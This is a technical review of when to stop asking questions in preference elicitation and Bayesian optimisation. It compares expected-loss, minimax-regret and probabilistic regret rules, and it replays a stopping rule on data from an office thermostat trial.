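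Bıyık and colleagues measure answers in bits, which avoids the unit of utility. Multiplying utilities and noise by ten leaves the number of bits unchanged. They let the penalty for a question depend on how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen or how easy it is to interpret. The designer must still convert all of these into bits, and no fixed rate converts bits into utility. In the laptop shop, the question about the customer's type is worth 0.45 per bit if answers are always right and 0.93 per bit if they are right 80% of the time. The question about the two gaming laptops is worth nothing.

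The office thermostat's designers could have compared the cost of stopping too early with much of the cost of a query, but they didn't. Both are time at the wrong temperature, which for a query is half an hour. Some participants in the trial seem to have felt the cost of the queries. Expecting the temperature to change again, they added comments such as "no need to change", which Awalgaonkar and colleagues read as attempts to avoid the discomfort.

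Both losses are amounts of discomfort, so we can compare them without choosing a unit. Participants used their offices from 9 am to 4 pm, or 14 half-hours a day, which is 840 half-hours over a season of 60 working days. If discomfort grows in proportion to the distance from the favourite temperature, half an hour at 3°C away is six times as bad as half an hour at half a degree away. Trying a temperature 3°C away for half an hour at the start of the season is then worthwhile if it has at least a 0.7% chance of correcting a half-degree error that would otherwise last all season. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, the chance must be at least 4.3%.

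By this calculation, ten queries may be too few. But it leaves out the annoyance of being asked, which may be what limits the number of questions. Awalgaonkar and colleagues mention fatigue and falling participation as obstacles to long surveys. A worker who starts ignoring the questions ends the interview whatever the expected loss is, and the paper gives no figure for how close anyone is to doing that.

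### The estimate is only as good as the model

Even when the unit and the exchange rate are settled, the scheme can't observe the loss, because that would require knowing the person's best option. It can only calculate the average loss over the posterior, which depends on the model. Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, includes this caveat in a related rule, which stops when the best option found is close enough to the optimum with high probability "under the model".

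In the earlier example, option A is certainly worth 0.6, and option B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The scheme asks whether the person would like B and assumes that answers are right 80% of the time, but this person is right only 60% of the time.

| "Yes" answers in a row | Estimated loss from recommending B | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.14 |

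With a threshold of 0.05, the scheme stops after the second "yes", when the actual expected loss is about five times the estimate. After a third "yes", it would be about 15 times. The relative error grows with more answers because the scheme gives each one too much weight.

The scheme can also go wrong because of its prior. Awalgaonkar and colleagues were unsure how much a worker's utility varies with temperature, so they deliberately gave the variance of the utility curve a vague prior. With the noise fixed at 1, this prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation is between 0.16 and 1.9. A loss of 0.05 is almost a third of the standard deviation at the lower end of that range and less than 3% at the upper end. Answers of "warmer" and "cooler" do little to narrow the range.

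Chajewska and colleagues used a simplified posterior to choose questions, because it made the calculation faster, but always tested the stopping rule on the full posterior. That protects the rule from errors in the simplification but not from a bad prior. They could compare estimated and actual losses only because they had each woman's recorded utilities. A clinic would use the scheme because it doesn't have those utilities, so it couldn't make the same comparison.

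### When the loss does have a number

The problem is much easier when the cost of searching and the loss from stopping too early are both in money. In Xie and colleagues' example, a company rents computers to find good settings for a model that it will use in its business. The search costs whatever the cloud provider charges, and the loss from stopping too early is the business value of the accuracy that the company misses. The company can compare these two amounts directly, although it does have to estimate what accuracy is worth.

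We can also measure the loss in dollars for one person choosing among investments, even if their utility isn't proportional to money. Suppose their utility for $y$ dollars is $\sqrt{y/100}$. An investment with an expected utility of 0.60 is then as good to them as a certain $36, and one with 0.65 is as good as a certain $42.25. Recommending the first instead of the second costs them $6.25. Multiplying the utility function by ten doesn't change this loss. If they value their time at $30 an hour, a 30-second question costs 25 cents, so it's worth asking if we expect it to reduce the loss by more than that. Converting to dollars doesn't correct a wrong utility function, and an hourly rate may not cover the annoyance of answering questions.

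In medical decisions, the loss from stopping too early has no price, but standard gambles can express it as a risk, and patients and doctors have to weigh risks anyway. The exchange rate between that risk and time spent on questions can be fairly rough. When a choice affects the chance of a miscarriage, most patients would probably answer questions for a few more minutes to get even a slightly better recommendation. A somewhat wrong rate would then add or remove only the last few questions, which are usually the least valuable.

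## Can a bound on regret replace an estimate of expected loss?

Expected loss is an average over possible utility functions, so a scheme can't calculate it without giving each one a probability. It can, however, calculate the largest loss its recommendation could cause under any utility function that fits the answers so far, without using probabilities, and stop asking once that loss is small enough.

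### The smallest worst case

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, build an elicitation scheme on this idea. Let $U$ be the set of utility functions that fit everything the person has said. The worst regret of recommending option $x$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(x) = \max_{u \in U}\,\max_{x'}\,\big[u(x') - u(x)\big].$$

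It is as if an opponent could choose the person's utility function from $U$ so as to make $x$ look as bad as possible. The scheme recommends the option with the smallest worst regret, which is called the minimax regret:

$$\mathrm{MMR} = \min_x \mathrm{MR}(x).$$

It stops when this falls below a tolerance, $\tau$.

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and cares about the commute and the space. The commute has weight $w$, between 0 and 1, and space has weight $1-w$. The central flat scores 1 for its commute and 0 for space, the outer flat scores the reverse, and the middle flat scores 0.6 for both. Asked to compare the central and outer flats, they say they prefer the central one, so $w$ must be at least 0.5.

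| Flat | Utility | Worst regret before the question | Worst regret after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | $w$ | 1 (if $w=0$) | 0.1 (if $w=0.5$) |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.4 (if $w=0$ or $1$) | 0.4 (if $w=1$) |
| Outer | $1-w$ | 1 (if $w=1$) | 1 (if $w=1$) |

Before the question, the scheme would recommend the middle flat, which can't fall more than 0.4 short of the best. Afterwards, it recommends the central flat. Only the middle flat could still be better, by at most 0.1, so the scheme stops if the tolerance is 0.15.

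If all values of $w$ were equally likely at the start, the expected loss after this answer would be only 0.01. Expected loss never exceeds the minimax regret, whatever probabilities we give the utility functions in $U$. With the same answers and threshold, a scheme that uses minimax regret therefore never stops sooner than one that uses expected loss, and it often asks more questions.

Some people want that caution. Boutilier and colleagues mention procurement clients who want a guarantee that they couldn't have saved much more, even when the odds of that are low. A limit on expected loss gives no such guarantee, which is why one woman in Chajewska and colleagues' tests could lose over four times the threshold. Limiting worst-case regret to the same threshold would have prevented that, though it would probably have required a longer interview. Boutilier and colleagues add that bounds on a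 person's utilities are often much easier to obtain than a sensible prior.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can also change the recommendation even when the new option isn't the one recommended. This would never happen under a scheme that maximises expected utility. Suppose we know only that $w$ is at least 0.25, and the outer flat isn't on the market. The worst regret is 0.35 for the central flat and 0.4 for the middle one, so the minimax regret scheme recommends the central flat. If the outer flat becomes available, the central flat's worst regret rises to 0.5, because the outer flat would be much better at $w = 0.25$. The middle flat's worst regret stays at 0.4, so the scheme switches to the middle flat.

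### Choosing queries that shrink the worst case

When the scheme calculates the worst regret of its recommendation, it also finds a rival, the option that would be best in that worst case. A simple strategy is to ask the person to compare the two. Before the first question about the flats, the recommendation is the middle flat, and the central flat is one of its two rivals. If the person prefers the central flat, $w$ is at least 0.6, the central flat is best for every remaining weight, and the minimax regret is zero. If they prefer the middle flat, the minimax regret falls to 0.2. Comparing the central and outer flats would have guaranteed 0.1 with either answer, so asking about the rival isn't always best. But finding the best question means recalculating the minimax regret for every possible answer to every possible question, which is feasible only for small problems.

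Boutilier and colleagues tested their strategies with another kind of query, about whether one number in the utility function is above a given value. This query can take the form of a standard gamble. In their model, a product's utility is a sum of terms that each depend on a few of its features, with upper and lower limits on each term's value for each combination of those features.

The simplest strategy is to find the number with the widest gap between its limits and ask whether it lies in the upper or lower half. If there are $n$ unknown numbers, every $n$ queries are guaranteed to at least halve an upper bound on the minimax regret. This is slow, since with 150 numbers each halving can take 150 queries. The "current solution" strategy instead halves the widest gap among only the numbers that affect the recommended product or its rival. An answer that raises the recommended product's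 lower limit, or reduces the rival's upper limit, shrinks the possible regret between them. The opposite answer may not help, so this strategy has no comparable guarantee.

It nevertheless reduced regret much faster in simulations than halving the widest gap overall, which spent queries on combinations of features that no available product had. On a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, the minimax regret began at about 18% of the best car's utility and was below 2% after 80 queries and almost zero after 160. On a house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to below 5% in about 120 queries. These figures are averages over 45 simulated users. Finding the exact minimax regret for the car problem took 83 seconds per query, but limiting the computation to five seconds produced queries that were virtually as good.

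Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car. Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 is a lot for an ordinary purchase but consider it reasonable when the stakes are high. The percentages are guaranteed upper bounds on regret, so the simulated users' actual regret could have been close to zero much earlier. The guarantee could not fail in these tests because every simulated user answered without error and had a utility function within the initial limits.

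Simulations can't show whether people would accept a recommendation chosen for its worst case. In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) therefore studied 40 people using UTPREF, which helps students find rental accommodation. The system keeps an incomplete model of the user's utility function and uses minimax regret to choose recommendations. They examined how well this finds the best or nearly the best home, and whether users understand and accept minimax regret as a criterion. They also examined whether queries that are valid in decision theory make the assessment more accurate.

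### When an answer is wrong

Suppose the person choosing a flat has a true weight of 0.3. The outer flat is worth 0.7 to them, the middle one 0.6 and the central one 0.3. They click on the central flat by mistake when asked to choose between it and the outer one. The scheme discards every weight below 0.5, including the true one, and recommends the central flat with a guarantee that its regret is at most 0.1, although its actual regret is 0.4.

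If the scheme now asks the person to choose between the central and middle flats, they correctly pick the middle one. That leaves weights from 0.5 to 0.6, and the middle flat is best at all of them. The scheme therefore calculates a minimax regret of zero and stops, although the person would prefer the outer flat. The earlier mistake permanently ruled out the low weights, whereas a Bayesian scheme would only have made them less probable, and later answers could have restored them.

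The mistake is also unlikely to be detected. Boutilier and colleagues' strategies ask only questions to which every possible answer is consistent with the earlier ones, so some utility function always fits all the answers, and no contradiction arises to show that something is wrong.

Even careful answers to questions about gambles can lead to wrong limits on a person's utilities. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis on minimax regret, points to strong evidence from psychology that people may systematically depart from expected utility theory. Someone who gives too much weight to a small chance of disaster will refuse gambles with a higher expected utility for them than the sure thing. The scheme will then set its lower limit on the sure thing's utility too high.

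Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, deal with errors by discarding less. If the person's answer to question $k$ is that A is better than B, the scheme requires only that

$$u(A) - u(B) \ge -\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \epsilon_k \le \Gamma.$$

Each $\epsilon_k$ is the size of an error, and $\Gamma$ is the limit on their total. The scheme keeps every utility function that fits the answers with a total error of at most $\Gamma$. The table shows what happens when the person chooses the central flat over the outer one.

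| Error budget $\Gamma$ | Weights that remain possible | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.4 |

A budget of 0.2 protects someone with a weight of 0.45, for whom the two flats are almost equally good. Protecting the person with a weight of 0.3 takes a budget of 0.4, which leaves the minimax regret the same as before the question. A budget therefore works when the options are almost equally good, but one large enough to cover a misclick can make an answer useless.

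Vayanos and colleagues intend the budget, which limits the size of wrong answers, for questions where the person values the options almost equally. They consider an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which limits the number of wrong answers, too conservative. Allowing one wrong answer would cover a mistake of any size, but the first answer would then rule out nothing, because it could be the wrong one.

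The designer also has to choose the budget $\Gamma$. For normally distributed errors in perceived utility with standard deviation $\sigma$, Vayanos and colleagues suggest a formula that sets $\Gamma$ from $\sigma$, the number of questions and the desired probability that the errors stay within the budget. For ten questions, $\sigma = 0.05$ and a probability of 95%, it gives $\Gamma = 0.37$. The designer therefore no longer needs a prior over utility functions, but does need to know how noisy the person's answers are, which is hard to learn from a short interview.

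Vayanos and colleagues fix the number of questions in advance instead of using regret to decide when to stop. They choose the questions so that the final recommendation will be as good as possible under the least helpful answers. In their tests on synthetic data, this gave lower worst-case regret than earlier methods. They also show how the method could help a homeless-services agency in Los Angeles choose a policy for allocating scarce housing.

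### Allowing a small chance of a larger regret

A limit on how often the regret is large is less strict than a limit on the worst case. Wilson's rule, which the last section mentioned for its caveat about the model, stops when the recommended option $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$P\big(\text{regret of } \hat{x} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Wilson's program, like Chajewska and colleagues', samples from the posterior, but it counts how often $\hat{x}$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best option instead of averaging the losses. It draws more samples when the result is close to the cut-off. Wilson used $\delta = 5\%$ and set aside half of that for errors in the estimate, so the true proportion had to reach 97.5%.

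We can compare the three kinds of rule on the flats, assuming again that all weights were equally likely at first. The person has correctly said they prefer the central flat to the outer one, and the scheme recommends the central flat.

| Measure | Value | Stop with a tolerance of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.01 | Yes |
| Probability that regret exceeds 0.05 | 10% | Not if $\delta$ is 5% |
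| Worst regret | 0.1 | No |

The probabilistic rule doesn't account for the size of the loss in the unlucky cases. It treats a 4% chance of losing 0.06 the same as a 4% chance of losing 0.9, although the expected losses are 0.0024 and 0.036. Unlike minimax regret, it also requires a prior.

Wilson tested the rule on Bayesian optimisation, where each trial of an option returns a noisy score. The proof that it eventually stops assumes a Gaussian process model, normally distributed noise and a search that would in time come arbitrarily close to every option. When the model was correct, 96% to 100% of searches ended within $\varepsilon$ of the best option, as intended. When the program had to estimate the model's settings from the data, the figures were 88% and 92% on functions with four parameters, and 64% on a standard test function with six. In a third of the six-parameter searches, the program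 overestimated how smooth the function was and settled on a false optimum. Wilson recommends priors that favour shorter lengthscales and larger variances, and a large fixed budget in case a poor model keeps the search going too long.

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, aim for the same guarantee with a formula instead of sampling. Their search always tries the option with the highest optimistic estimate, $m + k\sigma$, where $m$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $k$ is a multiplier. The basic bound takes three steps:

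1. Suppose every true score lies within $k$ standard deviations of its prediction.
2. The best option's score can't exceed its own optimistic estimate, which can't exceed that of the option tried. The option tried has a true score of at least $m - k\sigma$.
3. Its regret is therefore at most $(m + k\sigma) - (m - k\sigma) = 2k\sigma$.

The full bound adds a small term for options between the points of a grid, and Wang and colleagues tighten the bound by roughly 30%. The tightened bound is still cautious because $k$ has to be large enough for it to hold at every trial and across the whole range of options. In one example with four parameters, $k$ is about 10 after 20 trials. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the original bound on regret is 0.20 and the tightened one is 0.14, so a search with a tolerance of 0.1 couldn't stop even with a prediction this precise.

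They compared their rule with Wilson's, using $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5\%$ for most problems. The results below are for random functions with six parameters at the lower of two noise levels. Each search could run up to 512 trials and succeeded if it ended within 0.1 of the best score.

| Model settings | Wang and colleagues' rule | Wilson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 483 trials, 100% success | 14 trials, 96% success |
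| Estimated from the data | 124 trials, 72% success | 8 trials, 20% success |

When the model was right, Wilson's rule needed 14 trials, while Wang and colleagues' used almost the whole budget to reach the same conclusion. When the program had to learn the model's settings, neither rule succeeded 95% of the time, but Wilson's failed much more often. On two real problems in tuning machine-learning models, Wang and colleagues' rule succeeded 78% and 76% of the time, and Wilson's 62% and 60%. An elicitation scheme also has to learn its model from few answers, so the second row of the table is more relevant. Neither rule includes the cost of a trial, a weakness of several rules in Xie and colleagues' benchmark.

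These tests used numerical scores, not preference answers. Wilson's rule would be the easier of the two to adapt because it needs only samples from the posterior, which a scheme can draw whatever kind of question it asks, but the proof that the rule eventually stops would need new work. Wang and colleagues' bound depends on $\sigma$, the uncertainty about a single option's score. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so $\sigma$ could stay large however many questions the person answers. A version for preferences would have to use the uncertainty about those differences instead.

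### Stopping when few utility functions remain

A third approach stops when the set of possible utility functions is small, regardless of what the recommendation would be. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) applies it to people whose utility is a weighted sum of a product's features, with weights that add up to 1. The possible weights form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each answer to a comparison cuts off part of it.

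Their method finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron, then asks a round of questions. The slices for these questions all pass through the ball's centre, at right angles to one another. With $N$ features, a round takes $N-1$ questions and multiplies the radius by at most $\sqrt{1 - 1/(N-1)}$. The method stops when the radius is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.

Wei and colleagues' formula gives the largest number of questions this could take. If the first ball has a diameter of 1 and every remaining set of weights must be within 0.05 of the true one, the maximum is 18 questions with three features, 84 with five and 459 with ten. The proof assumes that the person never gives a wrong answer.

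If the set of possible weights is small, the regret is small too, because a small change in the weights can't change a product's utility much. But the regret can be small while the set is still large. If someone prefers the central flat to the middle one, $w$ could be anything from 0.6 to 1, yet the central flat is certainly the best of the three. A scheme designed to narrow the range of $w$ would still generate more questions, just as choosing questions by information gain produced one about two gaming laptops that the scheme would never recommend.

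Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani make a similar case in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* for queries based on regret, which reduce uncertainty only where it is relevant to products that exist. They apply this even to uncertainty about what a word means. A parent may call a car "safe" if it has airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast may mean that it has good brakes and roll bars. Their method considers the worst combination of meaning and utility function, and can leave "safe" partly undefined if a full definition wouldn't affect the choice of car.

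Shrinking the whole set makes more sense when the person's weights will guide many later decisions. Wei and colleagues give the example of a firm designing a new product, which needs to know whether customers want more or less of each feature.

### The tolerance still needs a unit

Minimax regret needs no prior, but someone has to set initial limits on the utility function, and the guarantee fails if the true function lies outside them. The probabilistic rules use a prior but don't require the exact expected loss. Both approaches still compare regret with a tolerance in units of utility.

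Wang and colleagues advise setting $\varepsilon$ to the smallest difference that matters for the decision. That is practical for a machine-learning model's error rate, but a person's utility has no familiar scale. Boutilier and colleagues' percentages don't solve this, because they depend on where the scale has its zero. A regret of 0.1 is 17% of a best option worth 0.6, but adding 1 to every utility makes it 6% without changing the person's preferences. In procurement, where utility can be what the buyer is willing to pay, the tolerance is a sum of money.

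A tolerance of zero needs no unit, because if the minimax regret is exactly zero, the recommended option is the best under every remaining utility function, whatever the scale. Reaching zero takes at most two comparisons with the three flats, but it can take far longer in larger problems, and Boutilier and colleagues show that in some, no finite number of their queries is enough. A tolerance of zero also relies on error-free answers, since allowing for mistakes adds utility functions under which another option might be better. Wilson's rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ would tolerate errors by requiring only a 95% probability that the option is the best. But if two flats were almost equally good, it could require a very large number of questions about a difference that the person would hardly notice.

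## Can one stop when the estimate and the answers have settled?

The rules in the last three sections all need a number that is hard to obtain, such as a loss, a penalty for each question or a tolerance. Without one, a designer can use the interview itself to decide when to stop. If the scheme keeps returning to the same option and the person keeps approving of it, more questions seem pointless. Awalgaonkar and colleagues ended their office trial this way. They also published every answer, so we can replay their rule and test simpler ones on the same data.

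### The thermostat's rule

The scheme stops after an answer if any one of these conditions holds:

1. The expected improvement was below 0.01 after each of the last three answers, the temperature has settled, and the last two answers were both "satisfied".
2. The expected-improvement ratio was below 1 after each of the last two answers, the temperature has settled, and the last two answers were both "satisfied".
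3. The occupant has answered ten queries.

The ratio is the previous expected improvement divided by the current one. The paper doesn't define a settled temperature. In the replay below, the temperature counts as settled when the last two queries were at the same setting.

The test for a low expected improvement should prevent a stop while some other temperature still looks promising, and requiring three low values in a row guards against a fluke. Requiring the temperature to settle matters when someone is satisfied at 26°C and then at 26.5°C, because that person is tolerant but the scheme hasn't yet picked a setting for them.

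The two "satisfied" answers are evidence that doesn't depend on the model being right. Only the stopping rule uses them, since the model's posterior ignores "satisfied" answers. Requiring two protects against a passing mood. If someone at the wrong temperature says "satisfied" one time in three, and the errors are independent, they will say it twice in a row one time in nine. The errors probably aren't independent, because half an hour later the occupant is wearing the same clothes and doing the same work. But the second query adds little discomfort, because the occupant spends it at a temperature they have just approved of.

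The budget ends the questioning for everyone who never meets the other conditions. Wang and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation, a search of this kind, typically stops after a fixed number of trials.

### Six office workers

The trial took place over 23 days in October 2018, in three identical private offices in West Lafayette, Indiana. The six participants were three men and three women aged 20 to 35, none of whom were familiar with the research. They did their normal work in their normal clothes and took breaks when they liked, but they couldn't change the thermostat. The researchers fixed the blinds and lighting to keep them from affecting the answers. Each participant started at 21°C to 22°C, about the lowest temperature the building could reach that day, and filled in a short web questionnaire after half an hour at each setting.

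The estimates below are the medians of the final posteriors. The last two columns come from the participants' answers.

| Participant | Estimated best (°C) | 95% credible interval | Width | Highest "warmer" | Lowest "cooler" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 23.4–24.7 | 1.3 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 21.9–23.1 | 1.2 | 22 | 23 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 22.0–24.0 | 2.0 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 22.6–24.0 | 1.4 | 22.5 | 24 |
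| 5 | 22.3 | 20.2–23.4 | 3.2 | 20 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 25.0 | 22.8–26.8 | 4.0 | 23.5 | 27 |

The intervals of participants 1 and 2 don't overlap, so no single setting would have been right for both. This supports learning each person's preference separately.

Awalgaonkar and colleagues take the participants' optional comments as a sign that the scheme had found the right temperatures. Participant 1, for example, wrote "I would prefer these conditions" on first reaching 24°C. But comments like this show that someone is comfortable, not that they are at their favourite temperature. Participant 6 wrote approving comments at 24.5°C, 25°C, 26°C and 26.5°C. Participant 4 called 22°C "good for me now" on the first query but later asked for more warmth at 22.5°C. A firmer test would have been to leave each office at the estimated temperature for a few days and see whether anyone complained, but the paper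 reports no follow-up of this kind.

### Replaying the rule

| Participant | Queries listed | Rule first met after | Which condition | Queries by the paper's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Low expected improvement | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | Low expected improvement | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Ratio | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | Low expected improvement | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Ratio, and budget | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Budget | 10 |

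Participant 1, for example, said "satisfied" at 24°C on the fifth and sixth queries, and the expected improvement was 0.006 after the fourth, fifth and sixth, so the rule stops after six. The paper's count is one query (half an hour) lower for each of the first four participants, probably because it leaves out the second "satisfied", which only confirmed the first.

The researchers didn't always stop when the stopping rule was met. Participants 1 and 4 each answered one more query. Participant 4 had just been satisfied twice at 23.5°C, and the extra query moved the room to 23°C, which they called "best of all".

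The thresholds on expected improvement did not affect when any of the six participants stopped. If we drop both expected-improvement tests and stop as soon as a participant is satisfied twice in a row at the same temperature, with the same budget of ten queries, the participants still stop after 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10 queries. Expected improvement still determined which temperatures to try, and so when to repeat one.

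### What was wrong with the expected-improvement tests

It is fortunate that the thresholds had no effect, because expected improvement does not seem to track how much had been learned. After participant 1 had answered "warmer" twice, the best temperature could still have been anywhere from 23.5°C to 28°C, yet the expected improvement was already down to 0.012. After eight answers from participant 3 had narrowed the range to about 1.5°C, it was 0.284. The paper lists 79 values of expected improvement for its six real and three simulated occupants, and none lies between 0.016 and 0.196. If expected improvement tracked gradual learning, some values would surely fall in that gap.

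The threshold of 0.01 also depends on the model's units, as any threshold on utility does. If Awalgaonkar and colleagues had set the noise in the answers to 2 instead of 1 and stretched the prior to match, every expected improvement would have doubled. The lowest value in the trial would have risen from 0.006 to 0.012. With the same preferences and answers, nobody could have met the first condition, and participants 1, 2 and 4 would have had to continue.

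The ratio doesn't have this problem, since doubling both values leaves it unchanged. But it has the earlier value on top, so it is below 1 when expected improvement has risen. Participant 3's expected improvement rose from 0.210 to 0.279 and then to 0.284, and the rule treated this as a reason to stop. A rise ordinarily means that there is more to gain by looking further, although one could argue that the questions have stopped helping if expected improvement is no longer falling. The intended ratio may have been the new value divided by the old one. That version would stop when expected improvement had fallen twice, which often happens early in an interview, when there is still a lot to learn.

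The last rises for participants 3 and 5 were also tiny, at 1.8% and 1.7%. If the improvement varies across the software's 3,000 sampled curves by about as much as its average, the sampling error alone is about 1.8%, so whether the condition held could easily have been due to chance.

A temperature the occupant has already tried can't beat the best one tried so far, so its expected improvement should be zero. Yet the scheme sent participant 3 back to 23°C, which the participant had already tried on the fourth query, with a listed expected improvement of 0.210 and then 0.279. The software must have calculated something other than the expected improvement the paper defines.

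### An interval narrower than 1°C

Another criterion from Awalgaonkar and colleagues is to stop when the 95% credible interval for the best temperature is less than 1°C wide. This criterion is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the units of utility. None of the six participants' intervals met it, and the narrowest, participant 2's, was 1.2°C wide.

More queries would probably not have helped. The intervals roughly match the gap between the highest setting at which a participant answered "warmer" and the lowest at which they answered "cooler". If someone is satisfied at 24°C and answers consistently, the nearest "warmer" can be no higher than 23.5°C and the nearest "cooler" no lower than 24.5°C, so the gap is at least 1°C. Participants 1 and 2 had reached this minimum. As long as the model ignores "satisfied", anyone who is satisfied at some setting is likely to keep an interval of at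 least 1°C.

The reverse happened with the two simulated occupants whose favourite temperatures fell between the half-degree settings. They never said "satisfied", so they would have used all ten questions under the trial's rule, although four answers or fewer had already narrowed the search to a degree or less. Stopping once the interval is narrow suits these people well. A scheme could sensibly stop after either two "satisfied" answers or a narrow interval, since each criterion covers people whom the other misses.

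### Does a wide interval matter?

The scheme stopped after participant 5's tenth query, which met the ratio condition although the interval was still 3.2°C wide. That remaining uncertainty may not matter, because participant 5 had said "satisfied" eight times in ten queries, at five different temperatures from 21°C to 23°C. Someone who is equally happy at all five loses nothing whichever one the thermostat picks.

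What matters is the loss of utility, which depends on how sharply utility falls away from the peak as well as on the interval. Suppose utility drops by $c\,d^2$ at a distance of $d$ degrees from the favourite temperature. If the favourite is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width $w$, and the scheme recommends the middle, the expected loss is

$$\frac{c\,w^2}{12}.$$

A fussy person with $c = 1$ and a range of 1.2°C has an expected loss of 0.12, while a tolerant person with $c = 0.05$ has a smaller expected loss, 0.07, despite a wider range of 4°C. Wilson's rule has an advantage here over any limit on the width of the range, because it depends on whether the recommended option is nearly as good as the best one. On a flat curve, that can be true long before anyone knows where the peak is.

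It is hard to tell a flat utility curve from an unexplored one, because both produce a wide interval and only the "satisfied" answers distinguish them. By the fifth query, participant 5 had been satisfied at 21°C and 23°C, too cold at 20°C and too warm at 23.5°C. If their utility has a single peak, every temperature between 21°C and 23°C is at least as good as the worse of those two. The scheme then tested settings between 21.5°C and 22.5°C for another two and a half hours, and the participant was satisfied every time.

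A comfortable range can be more useful for running a building than a single best temperature. Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite a study of energy use in which a thermostat that picked the best setting each day within 1°C of 22.5°C saved 7.5% on average, compared with always staying at 22.5°C. The savings rose to 12.7% within 2°C and 16.4% within 3°C. For participants 5 and 6, the scheme could have reported the range, and the setting within it could then have been chosen to lower the energy bill.

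### Stopping when the scheme stops moving

A stopping rule can also be based on the proposed questions rather than the answers. Lorenz, Monti and colleagues (2015), in *Stopping criteria for boosting automatic experimental design using real-time fMRI*, proposed such a rule for brain scanning, where time in the scanner is expensive and subjects lose concentration. Their program searched 361 combinations of sounds and images for the one that most strongly activated one brain region relative to another. It stopped when the distance between the last combination shown and the next one proposed fell below a threshold, on the reasoning that a program that keeps proposing nearly the same combination has finished exploring.

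They tried the rule on recordings of nine earlier runs with five people. In six runs the distance fell to zero, and stopping then would have saved up to seven observations without making the predicted optimum less accurate. In the other three it never reached zero, which they took as a sign that those runs were too short. They judged accuracy against the combination they expected from earlier research, so each person's true optimum remains unknown.

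Lorenz and colleagues point out that the rule can fail if there are two peaks, because the program may jump between them for ever. *Optimization, fast and slow* (2018) describes the opposite problem, in which a single small step near the current favourite can end the search while whole regions remain unexplored. The user therefore has to choose the threshold carefully.

The thermostat data show how much the threshold matters. The table compares several rules, each with a maximum of ten queries.

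| Stop when | Queries for participants 1–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's full rule holds | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 50 |
| The next setting is the same as the last | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 45 |
| The next setting is within half a degree of the last | 4, 3, 3, 6, 2, 3 | 21 |
| The participant first says "satisfied" | 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 3 | 17 |

The half-degree rule does surprisingly well. If the scheme had stopped when the rule was met and adopted the setting it was about to try, the six offices would have ended up at 24°C, 22.5°C, 23°C, 23°C, 23°C and 26.5°C. Every participant said "satisfied" each time they experienced the setting chosen for their office, and all six settings lie inside the final credible intervals. The rule would have saved 29 queries, or 14.5 hours. On the simulated occupants, it stops after five, two and four queries, at settings no more than 0.34°C from the true favourite.

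Stopping at the first "satisfied" is faster still but less safe. It would have left participant 4 at 22°C, outside their final interval, and participant 3 at 23.5°C, where they later asked for something cooler. Participants 5 and 6 would have been fine.

These results don't establish that two or three questions are enough for a thermostat, because we are choosing among rules after seeing six people's answers and judging the rules by those same answers. The half-degree rule also benefits from the fact that a temperature dial has one dimension and, for most people, utility has one peak along it. Once the scheme is taking small steps between a "warmer" and a "cooler", no other region is left to search. The warning in *Optimization, fast and slow* applies in full to flats or animation settings, where many other regions could remain unexplored.

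### A small chance of something better

Lorenz and colleagues proposed a second rule to get round the choice of a distance. The program stops when the next candidate has less than a 5% chance of beating the best result so far. With $m$ for the candidate's predicted value, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of that prediction and $b$ for the best so far, the chance is

$$\mathrm{PI} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-b}{\sigma}\right).$$

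Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change this probability, so a 5% threshold means the same thing in any units. In the six scanning runs where the distance reached zero, the probability was also below 5% at that point.

The rule's drawback is that it ignores how much better the candidate might be. Two of the candidate temperatures in the earlier worked example had predicted utilities of 0.75 and 0.60, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.40, against a best so far of 0.80. Both have a 31% chance of being better, but the second one's expected improvement is four times as large. Under this rule, a tolerant person could therefore have to answer questions for a long time, because on a nearly flat curve another temperature can easily have a 40% chance of being better by an amount that the person would never notice.

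The test also checks only one candidate. If twenty options each had an independent 4% chance of beating the current best, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did. The program also repeats the test after every observation, which gives it many chances to stop wrongly. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but leave the correction to future work, because nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be.

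### When the recommendation stays the same

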